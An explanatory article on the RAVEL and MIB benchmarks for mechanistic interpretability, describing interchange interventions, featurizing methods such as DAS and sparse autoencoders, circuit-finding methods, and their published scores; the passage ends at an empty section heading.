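# RAVEL and MIB: Two Benchmarks for Comparing Interpretability Methods

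## Why do interpretability methods need a common test?

RAVEL and MIB are two benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. They score the methods researchers use to look inside models, whereas most AI benchmarks score the models themselves. A method produces a hypothesis about where a language model represents a concept, or which parts of the model carry out a task. The benchmark tests the hypothesis by altering the model there and checking its output. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) dates from 2024 and covers facts about things, such as a city's country and continent. MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) followed in 2025. It covers more tasks and models, and includes part of RAVEL.

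The first benchmark, *RAVEL* (2024), comes from Jing Huang, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts of Stanford, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, and Atticus Geiger of the Pr(Ai)²R Group (Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research). Geiger is the group's principal investigator, and the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $737,000 for work he leads.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) had a much larger team of 23 people at a dozen institutions, with Aaron Mueller and Geiger sharing first authorship. The paper's contribution statement credits Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion alone with conceiving the benchmark. It lists Geiger as one of three track leaders and as a contributor to coding, baseline evaluations and writing. His intellectual stake goes beyond these roles, because he is also first author of the papers behind one of MIB's two tracks and behind distributed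 alignment search (DAS), a method that does well in both benchmarks.

### Neurons, features and ad hoc tests

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden vector, at each layer for each token (word or piece of a word) in its input. In both benchmarks, "neuron" means any single dimension of such a vector. Huang and colleagues start from the view that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron helps represent several concepts. Many methods therefore use a function called a featurizer to map the hidden vector into another space whose dimensions may be easier to interpret. A feature is one or more dimensions of the new space that a researcher proposes as the representation of a concept.

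In late 2026 this premise came under dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that the field had misread its classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons must be kept on each token to leave the predictions of 23 open models almost unchanged. Bigger models need more neurons, and within the Gemma 3 family the count rises roughly twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. In language models, the disputed neurons are the hidden units of MLP layers, which process each token separately. RAVEL and MIB intervene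 mostly on the residual stream, the hidden vector to which each layer adds its output. Each dimension of that vector sums contributions from many units, so it could still mix concepts even if every MLP neuron represented only one.

Before RAVEL, nobody had tested these featurizers against each other on their ability to isolate concepts. Papers introducing new methods came with their own demonstrations. Mueller and colleagues object to ad hoc evaluations whose metrics may not generalize, and note that papers on circuit methods tend to use one or two tasks and one or two models. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), for example, introduced DAS on two tasks with obvious algorithmic solutions and reported perfect scores on both. These results are a strong proof of concept, but they give little indication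 of whether DAS would beat a sparse autoencoder on a language model with billions of parameters.

Huang and colleagues set out four requirements for an interpretability method. It should be faithful, meaning that it represents the model accurately. It should be causal, measuring how a component affects the model's output. Its findings should generalize to similar inputs that the model handles correctly. It should also isolate individual concepts, so that changing a feature for a city's continent changes the continent but not the language. RAVEL focuses on the last requirement, which is why its full name includes the word "entanglements".

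Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark a claim about what should matter to a field. With MIB, they claim that much of mechanistic interpretability aims to locate task mechanisms or specific concepts precisely and to confirm them by causal experiment. A method with another purpose, such as finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, could score badly on MIB and still serve that purpose well.

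### Swapping the carried one

The main experiment in both benchmarks is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. MIB illustrates it with addition. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers the way schoolchildren do. A human-written causal model of that procedure has variables for the four digits and one for the carry, which is 1 when the ones digits sum to more than 9 and 0 otherwise.

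The base input is 17+25. Since 7 and 5 make 12, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The counterfactual input is 30+47, where 0 and 7 make 7, so the carry is 0. If we run the causal model on the base input but set the carry to 0, its value on the counterfactual input, the ones digit is still 2. The tens digit becomes 1+2+0=3, so the answer is 32.

A researcher can use the same operation on the language model to test a proposal that certain features of a hidden vector hold the carry. The researcher runs the model on 30+47 and records those features, then runs it on 17+25 with the recorded values in place of the originals. An output of 32 would be one piece of evidence for the proposal. If the model still answers 42, replacing the features had no effect on this sum. An answer of 77 would suggest that the features hold the whole result of 30+47. This example is only an illustration, and Mueller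 and colleagues found little sign of a carry variable in the models they tested.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{H}$ for the causal model, $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $X$ for the variable, $\Pi_X$ for the features that supposedly hold it, and $b$ and $c$ for the base and counterfactual inputs, the test is whether

$$\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow \mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{H}(c),\,X)}(b) \;=\; \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{N}(c),\,\Pi_X)}(b).$$

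Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the causal model and the network agree. When they agree under every possible intervention, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplification that stays true to how the network works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares this to how scientists study the weather, replacing a vast number of tightly connected small variables with a few large ones. Unlike with the weather, researchers can measure and set every small variable in a neural network exactly. The theory is meant to rule out "just-so" stories, which are explanations that sound right but have no connection to the network's internals.

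A researcher could also probe a component by adding noise to it, or by fixing it at zero or some other constant. Both benchmarks mainly use values from a second real input instead, because most values a hidden vector could be given never occur when the model processes text, and odd behaviour in such a state is poor evidence of how the model normally works. Interchange interventions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Each part of the combined vector comes from a real input, but there may be no prompt that produces the two together, such as the carry from one sum with everything else from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem.

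### How the methods choose what to swap

The crudest choice is the entire hidden vector, which both benchmarks include as a baseline. It transfers the target concept along with everything else encoded at that location.

Binary masking, or DBM, keeps the original dimensions and learns which of them to swap. (The D stands for "differential" in RAVEL and "desiderata-based" in MIB.) Each dimension gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of base and counterfactual values. Training repeatedly performs interchange interventions and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to move the model's output towards the answer the swap should produce. A falling "temperature" pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. RAVEL adds a penalty for selecting many dimensions.

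DBM can fail on a network that does have the right structure, as Geiger and colleagues show with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The network rotates its two inputs, each 0 or 1, by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden neurons. It then adds those values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. This gives the correct output for all four inputs. On the base input (0, 1), the hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose we replace the first with its value on (1, 1), about 0.60. If the first neuron held p, the network would now output "true", but the result is about −0.26, so it outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly p and the experiment succeeds. The network does represent both variables, but each is spread over both neurons.

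DAS searches for such a rotation. It learns $k$ directions at right angles to each other and swaps only the part of the hidden vector that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{counterfactual}},$$

where the rows of $W$ are the $k$ directions and $k$ is the researcher's choice. Its supervision is the same as DBM's, namely the answer that the model should give after each swap. RAVEL's authors also devised a multi-task version of DAS, which trains on leaving other attributes unchanged as well.

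Principal component analysis (PCA) also rotates the vector, but it doesn't use labels. It finds the perpendicular directions along which a collection of hidden vectors varies most. A direction of high variance may not correspond to a concept, and PCA doesn't show what each direction encodes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is also trained without labels. This small network expands a hidden vector into a much longer list of features and then rebuilds the vector from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs that expand 4,096 dimensions into 16,384 features. MIB uses the existing SAE collections GemmaScope and LlamaScope.

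SAEs have a weakness in interchange interventions, which translate a vector into features, change some of them, and translate the result back. A rotation can be reversed exactly, up to rounding, but an SAE rebuilds the vector imperfectly. The model would therefore receive a slightly wrong vector even if nothing were swapped, and the larger the error, the less we can learn from the experiment about the original model. MIB corrects for this by adding the base input's reconstruction error back after the swap. However, any trace of the concept that the SAE failed to capture then stays at its base value and works against the swap.

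A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to predict an attribute, such as a city's continent, from the hidden vector. RAVEL uses an adversarial variant. One part of the procedure removes a set of directions from the vector while a classifier tries to recover the attribute from what remains, and the directions whose removal hurts the classifier most become the feature. The training doesn't check whether the language model uses those directions. A hidden vector can contain information that plays no role in the model's answer, and the interchange intervention is meant to detect this.

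PCA and SAEs need a further step to select the relevant features from thousands. RAVEL uses a classifier that predicts the attribute, and keeps the features to which the classifier gives weight. MIB uses DBM, which selects features by the effects of changing them. Huang and colleagues list the supervision of PCA and SAEs as "none", which is true of the featurizers but not of this selection step. DAS still has an advantage, because it fits its features to the concept while PCA and SAEs fix theirs in advance, and this accounts for part of any gap between them.

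### Variables and circuits

Researchers use all of these methods to look for a causal variable, which is a particular concept at a particular place in a model. Much other work in the field aims to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for a task. MIB has one track for circuits and another for causal variables. To test a circuit, researchers put counterfactual values into everything outside it. If the circuit is responsible for the task, the model's answer should barely change. To test a variable, they change the proposed features, and the answer should change exactly as the causal model predicts.

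Circuit methods, most of which estimate how much each component or connection matters, don't require a guess about intermediate steps. A circuit for addition could pass its test and still leave open whether anything inside it represents a carried one. To search for a variable, researchers must first guess the algorithm and then look for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where." If the search fails, the guess may have been wrong, or the featurizer may have been too weak to find a variable that exists.

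Narrower tests of both kinds already existed. CausalGym (2024) compares featurizing methods on linguistic tasks. InterpBench (2024) provides models trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check a proposed circuit against the true one. Its tasks are fairly simple because people have to design the circuits by hand. MIB uses the same idea for one extra model in its circuit track. Its other models are ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows.

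## How does RAVEL test whether a method can separate attributes, and which methods did best?

RAVEL uses related facts about the same entity, covering five types of entity and 23 attributes. A model that can name the country Paris is in can usually also name the city's continent and language. Much of this information passes through the same hidden vectors, which makes it hard to isolate one attribute.

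| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

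Huang and colleagues chose attributes that relate to each other in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Latitude and longitude are both numbers but are only weakly related.

RAVEL uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt asks for one attribute of an entity, either in plain text ("Paris is in the continent of") or as an unfinished JSON record. An entity prompt, taken from Wikipedia, only mentions the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". Base inputs are always attribute prompts, while counterfactual inputs can be either kind.

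The dataset is split into training and test sets in two ways. The Entity split puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter in the test set, so it tests a method on entities, such as cities, that were not in the training data. The Context split divides the prompt templates instead, so it tests a method on the same entities with new wording.

A method can't find where a model represents a fact that the model doesn't know, so researchers keep only the entities and templates on which the model is most accurate. For Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, this left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities. The model's accuracy on these entities ranged from 94% to 97%, depending on the entity type.

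### Scoring a swap

Suppose a method proposes a feature for "continent". The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but gives the feature the value it has on "Tokyo is a large city". If the model answers "Asia", the swap counts as a success for the Cause score. The researcher then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the swap counts as a success for the Iso (isolation) score. An answer of "Japanese" would mean that the feature also affects language.

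For a target attribute $A$ out of the set $\mathcal{A}$, Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the counterfactual entity's value of $A$. Iso is the share after which it still gives the base entity's value of another attribute $A^*$, averaged over all the others:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} P(\text{the answer for } A^* \text{ is still the base entity's}),$$

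$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big].$$

Averaging Disentangle over attributes gives the score for an entity type, and averaging over the five types gives the headline number.

In an ideal case, where the model knows every fact and the two entities differ in every attribute, a Disentangle score of 50% means that the method has separated nothing. Swapping the entire hidden vector would turn every answer about Paris into the answer for Tokyo, so Cause would be 100%, Iso 0% and Disentangle 50%. Changing nothing would give 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, which is again 50% on Disentangle.

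Both strategies score lower with a real model. Llama2-7B gets about 5% of the prompts wrong without intervention, so changing nothing would score about 48%, plus a little for pairs of entities that happen to share a value.

Swapping the full vector does worse than that, at about 40%. Huang and colleagues intervene on a single vector in the residual stream, in one layer and at the last token of the entity's name ("is" in "Par-is"). The model can still draw on the other tokens of the original name, so the swap may not fully replace one entity with the other. PCA's detailed scores show this effect, because PCA usually did best with its largest features and so came close to a full swap. For the past tense of unseen verbs, it scored 95.3% on Cause and 4.6% on Iso, almost exactly the pattern expected if one entity fully replaced the other. For the birth year of unseen laureates, it scored only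 2.3% on Cause and 30.8% on Iso, so the swap disturbed most of the other answers but rarely carried over the new birth year.

### Results on Llama2-7B

| Method | Training signal | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | results of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
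| DAS | results of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DBM | results of swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | results of swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Methods with more supervision generally rank higher. Those trained on the results of interchange interventions score highest. Among these, DAS, which rotates the vector, beats DBM, which is evidence that the model spreads attributes over many neurons. The best scores are still modest, given that a method can get about 48 by doing nothing.

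By that standard, the SAE separated attributes very little on average. For some attributes, its features barely affected the model. On unseen cities, for example, its language feature scored 91.8% on Iso and 5.0% on Cause. But this is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 sentences per entity type, whereas Google DeepMind trained its later Gemma Scope SAEs on billions of tokens. Huang and colleagues' classifier may also have missed SAE features that the model uses.

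A linear classifier predicted a laureate's birth year from the hidden vector with 100% accuracy in the Context setting, but with 1% accuracy in the Entity setting, where the laureates were not in the training set. In the Context setting, the classifier can memorize which vector goes with which year. The Entity column is therefore the better guide to whether a method generalizes.

Ordinary DAS and DBM train only for Cause, so nothing discourages them from choosing a feature that changes everything about a city. The multi-task versions add the other half of the score to the training loss:

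$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(A^*).$$

Each term is a cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the right answer. The right answer is the counterfactual entity's value in the first term and the base entity's value in the others.

The extra terms raised DAS's score by 3.6 points on the Entity split and 8.3 on the Context split, but often lowered Cause. On unseen cities, Iso rose from 51.3% to 89.8% while Cause fell from 73.0% to 57.1%. On unseen verbs, the score was lower than plain DAS's (49.5 against 51.8) because the features for past tense and singular now changed their own attribute less than 3% of the time. For Nobel laureates on the Context split, however, Iso rose from 42.4% to 86.9% with no loss in Cause.

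### Attributes that stayed entangled

With plain DAS, changing a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time, partly because many time zone names begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". Multi-task DAS greatly reduced such side effects but could not isolate country from language or latitude from longitude. Its language feature had an Iso score of 90.3% on new prompts, but changed the language only 20.0% of the time. Language and continent were easier to separate.

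All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs of attributes, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. A city's main language mostly follows from its country. If the model works out the language from the country, changing one should change the other, and a perfect Iso score is the wrong target. Huang and colleagues accept that perfect separation may be impossible for some pairs, and treat such failures as information about how the model organizes knowledge. But all five methods select either dimensions or linear directions in the same vector, so the failures could also come from a limitation the methods share.

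Separation improves with depth, at least for the country feature, the only one the paper follows through the layers. In the earliest of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, the country features that multi-task DAS found did not work on unseen cities. From layer 8, intervening on them changed the country fairly reliably, but the Iso score was only about 0.5. Iso reached about 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked.

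These results come from one model and one token position per entity. Even a perfect method would score poorly on an attribute that the model spreads over several tokens or layers. The published scores also come from single runs, so small gaps in the table, such as the 1.5 points between DBM and its multi-task version on unseen entities, may not reflect real differences.

### Open SAEs and automatic search

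Two follow-up papers from Geiger's group addressed the weak SAE baseline and the fixed token position. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four SAEs that other researchers had released for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model. They used only the country and continent attributes and 40 cities whose names are each a single token. They selected SAE features with DBM instead of a classifier, which removed one of the disadvantages SAEs had in the original comparison.

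DAS scored about 95%, so the model has separate linear subspaces for the two facts. An SAE whose features spanned those subspaces could have matched it. Of the four SAEs, only OpenAI's reached the level of the plain neurons, around 70%. One problem was that some of the SAEs reconstructed the model's vectors poorly. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 vector with each SAE's reconstruction and swapped nothing, OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of the model's knowledge of the cities, Joseph Bloom's preserved only about half, and one of Apollo Research's two preserved almost none.

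The neuron baseline's 70% score may overstate how well it separates attributes. At layer 1, DBM swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent. In both cases the model was right about the country roughly 97% of the time and about the continent a little under half the time. If almost half of the city pairs shared a continent, swapping nearly all or nearly none of the neurons would produce similar numbers. In that case, the neurons and the best SAE both barely separated country from continent.

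The other follow-up removes the need to choose a token position by hand. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a hypernetwork, meaning a network that produces the settings for another procedure. It receives a description such as "the country of a city" and can read the model's hidden vectors for both prompts. It then pairs tokens in the base prompt with tokens in the counterfactual prompt, and adapts a learned set of directions to the concept. The adaptation is a reflection,

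$$H = I - 2\,\frac{vv^\top}{v^\top v},$$

where the hypernetwork computes the vector $v$ from the description and the two prompts. A reflection keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so the final swap works as in ordinary DAS.

On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each entity type and 80.7 with a single hypernetwork for all five types, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. Training HyperDAS for one attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS. But HyperDAS needed less memory for the whole dataset, because multi-task DAS learns a separate feature for each of the 23 attributes.

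A method this flexible could learn to edit the model instead of interpreting it. For example, the hypernetwork could check whether the prompt is about the target attribute and intervene only if it is, which would earn a high score without finding any feature for the concept. Sun and colleagues block this shortcut by hiding the part of the base prompt that reveals the attribute. They also force a one-to-one pairing of tokens at test time. In one test, a version that blended many hidden vectors scored about 94% with soft pairings but failed completely with strict ones.

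It is unclear what HyperDAS's extra points mean. If a concept has one location, a method should read and write it there. But for city names of three tokens, the best version of HyperDAS usually reads from the last token and writes to the second-last. When the researchers pushed it to treat the two prompts alike, its average fell to 76.9, barely above multi-task DAS. Much of the improvement therefore depends on treating the prompts differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of locating a concept.

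### RAVEL inside SAEBench

Most researchers who now report a RAVEL score get it from SAEBench, a suite for comparing SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses RAVEL as one of eight metrics and applies it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It keeps two entity types with three attributes each: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. A multi-task binary mask, trained on 7,000 examples, selects the SAE features. Half the examples train the mask to change the target attribute, and half train it to preserve the others.

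SAEs typically score around 0.7 on this version, compared with just under 0.5 in the 2024 table. The increase is weak evidence of progress in SAEs, because the model, the attributes and the selection method all changed. SAEBench leaves out hard cases such as birth years and longitudes, and it trains its mask on the same kind of swaps it uses for scoring. It is fairer to compare the SAE scores with the 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained by training multi-task DAS and a mask together on the same data.

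In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, did best on RAVEL. They were slightly worse than some other SAEs at rebuilding hidden vectors from few active features, the usual measure of quality. RAVEL scores also tended to be higher for SAEs with more than 400 features active at a time, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that allowing fewer active features pushes several concepts into one feature.

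Chanin audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). When he scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, Disentangle varied by only 0.2% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), while Cause varied by 2.8% and Iso by 2.5%. If Cause and Iso had varied independently, Disentangle, which is their average, would have varied by almost 2%, so a rise in one must nearly always have come with a fall in the other. The mask seems to balance the two differently on each run. A single run therefore gives a quite dependable Disentangle score but not a dependable Cause score. Chanin estimates that two SAEs must differ by about 0.075 on Cause, but only 0.004 on Disentangle, for one run of each to tell them apart.

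Chanin also trained four slightly different kinds of Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four kinds. These were Disentangle, four measures of reconstruction quality, and two scores from a large set of probing tasks. On Cause, a different kind scored best in each of the three training runs.

It is harder to establish whether Disentangle measures the right thing. Chanin checked several other metrics on artificial data with known true features, but he could not include RAVEL because it needs a real language model to intervene on. He did find that RAVEL detects severe damage to an SAE. Shuffling the directions that the SAE uses to rebuild the vector cut its RAVEL score from about 0.70 to 0.29, while its probing scores hardly changed.

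A new kind of SAE has since made a large gain on this metric. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, replace the usual single-pass encoder with repeated steps in which overlapping features compete to explain the hidden vector. With 524,288 features, their method scored 0.827 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.748 for a standard design of the same size and about 0.756 for Gemma Scope. The gap is far larger than the noise Chanin measured, and the score is close to the 0.87 from supervised training, though the method takes more computation.

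## How does MIB compare methods for finding circuits, and which did best?

MIB covers whole tasks, not just facts about entities. Its two tracks share the four tasks below, and the causal variable track also includes part of RAVEL.

| Task | What the model has to do | Examples | Models in the circuit track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary" | 40,000 | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
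| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | about 75,000 | Llama-3.1 |
| Multiple choice | Give the letter of an object's colour, which the question states | 260 | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | Answer multiple-choice school science questions | about 7,500 | Gemma-2 (Easy set), Llama-3.1 (Easy and Challenge sets) |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them heavily. They included the other two, less-studied tasks because progress on a few familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. Most of the gaps in the last column are for tasks the model can't do. GPT-2 Small, for example, answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly.

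MIB fixes the counterfactual inputs for every example, because the choice of counterfactual largely determines what a circuit has to explain. For IOI, the circuit track replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Bob". The sentence then no longer indicates whether Mary or John receives the apple, so a circuit can pass the test only if it contains the components that use the repeated name.

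Researchers can develop a method on public data, but the two online leaderboards score submissions on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

### Scoring circuits of many sizes

MIB treats a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects one node's output to a later node's input. With counterfactual values in place of everything outside the circuit, researchers measure $m$, the gap between the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) for the right answer and for a wrong one. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ in network $\mathcal{N}$ is

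$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component at its counterfactual value. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's preference for the right answer, and 1 means that it recovers exactly the full preference. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

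Some methods select edges, others nodes or single neurons, so MIB needs a common measure of size. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including half of its neurons counts as half of each edge:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the whole model gives the proportion $k$.

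Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task well, while others wanted every component with a strong effect, including those that cause mistakes. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid and give each its own score:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). Because MIB uses many sizes, a method's score doesn't depend on the cutoff its inventors chose between important and unimportant edges.

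Here is an invented example with four sizes:

| Proportion of edges | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

For CPR, we multiply the width of each interval by the average faithfulness at its two ends and add the results: 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.90. The same calculation on the distances gives a CMD of 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.08. Perfect faithfulness at every size would also give a CPR of 0.90 over this range. The example matches that score because the overshoot at 0.5 cancels the shortfall at small sizes, whereas CMD counts both as errors.

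The example also shows that large circuits dominate both scores, because the interval from half the edges to all of them makes up half of the total width. This is why random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75 in MIB, the same scores as a method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half the model. A method that failed completely with up to 1% of the edges but was perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of only about 0.01. A near-perfect CMD is therefore weak evidence about very small circuits, which are the easiest to study by hand.

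Neither score has a known best or worst value for a real model. The extra model, a small six-layer transformer for IOI, partly makes up for this because its circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues could use it to check whether a method gives higher scores to the true edges. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen false one, so guessing should give about 0.5.

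### How the methods choose edges

Exact activation patching replaces the value on one edge with its counterfactual value, records how much $m$ changes, and repeats this for every edge. This measures each edge's effect directly but requires a separate model run per edge. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so they ran exact patching only on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 and the small known-circuit model.

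Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the base and counterfactual inputs, and $a_v$ is the input to $v$. The method assumes that $m$ changes along a straight line, which is often wrong. Suppose that $m$ rises in step with a value until the value reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the value is 2 on the base input and 0 on the counterfactual, swapping it lowers $m$ by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP would estimate no effect.

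EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the same example, the slope is 1 at 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Multiplying the average slope of 0.4 by the change of 2 gives an estimate of 0.8, much closer to the true value of 1. MIB tests two versions, both with five steps. EAP-IG-inputs blends the two prompts' input embeddings and lets the model compute everything that follows. EAP-IG-activations blends the internal values directly, one layer at a time, which takes more computation.

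Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over the edges instead of scoring each edge separately. Training keeps the output of the partly replaced model close to the original while penalizing the number of edges kept. This lets UGS account for edges that matter only in combination, but it needs too much memory for the larger models. Information flow routes use no counterfactuals and don't test whether an edge affects the answer. They count an edge as important if the vector one node writes is very similar to the vector the next node reads.

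Most of these methods score each edge, and Mueller and colleagues build a circuit from the top-ranked edges. They rank edges by score for CPR and by the score's absolute value for CMD, which selects the edges with the largest effects in either direction.

### EAP-IG leads, but not on the known circuit

The table shows public test scores averaged over the 11 combinations of task and model, counting the two ARC sets separately. The patching methods use counterfactual values except where noted.

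| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Node patching with IG | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Node patching | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

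EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both scores. Its lead was large on CPR but tiny on CMD, where plain EAP almost matched it with less compute. UGS came close to EAP-IG on CMD for IOI, scoring 0.03 on both models it could run on. It was behind on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5 (0.20 against 0.08).

Node-level circuits did badly on CMD, probably because each node brings in many edges, useful or not. They did better on CPR for multiple choice, where node patching with IG scored 1.87 on Llama-3.1 against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. Counterfactual values gave more faithful circuits than average values. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test uses counterfactual values.

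Exact patching, which the other patching methods approximate, had the best scores for IOI on GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30. On Qwen-2.5, however, its CMD for the same task was 0.49, much worse than the 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples because exact patching is so slow, and the effect of replacing one edge may not predict the effect of replacing many together. On the known circuit, exact patching scored only 0.28, so it tended to rank true edges below false ones. Using too few examples would not easily explain this, because noise alone should pull the score towards 0.5.

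The other methods also rank differently when tested against the known circuit. Information flow routes tie with EAP-IG-inputs on this test, though the circuits they find in real models are not much more faithful than random ones. This may be a peculiarity of one tiny model, but it leaves some doubt about whether the most faithful method is also the best at finding the true edges.

Most scores barely changed on the private test set. The clearest exception is CPR on ARC Challenge, where EAP-IG-inputs fell from 0.98 to 0.31, close to the 0.25 that random circuits scored.

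### Attempts to beat the baselines

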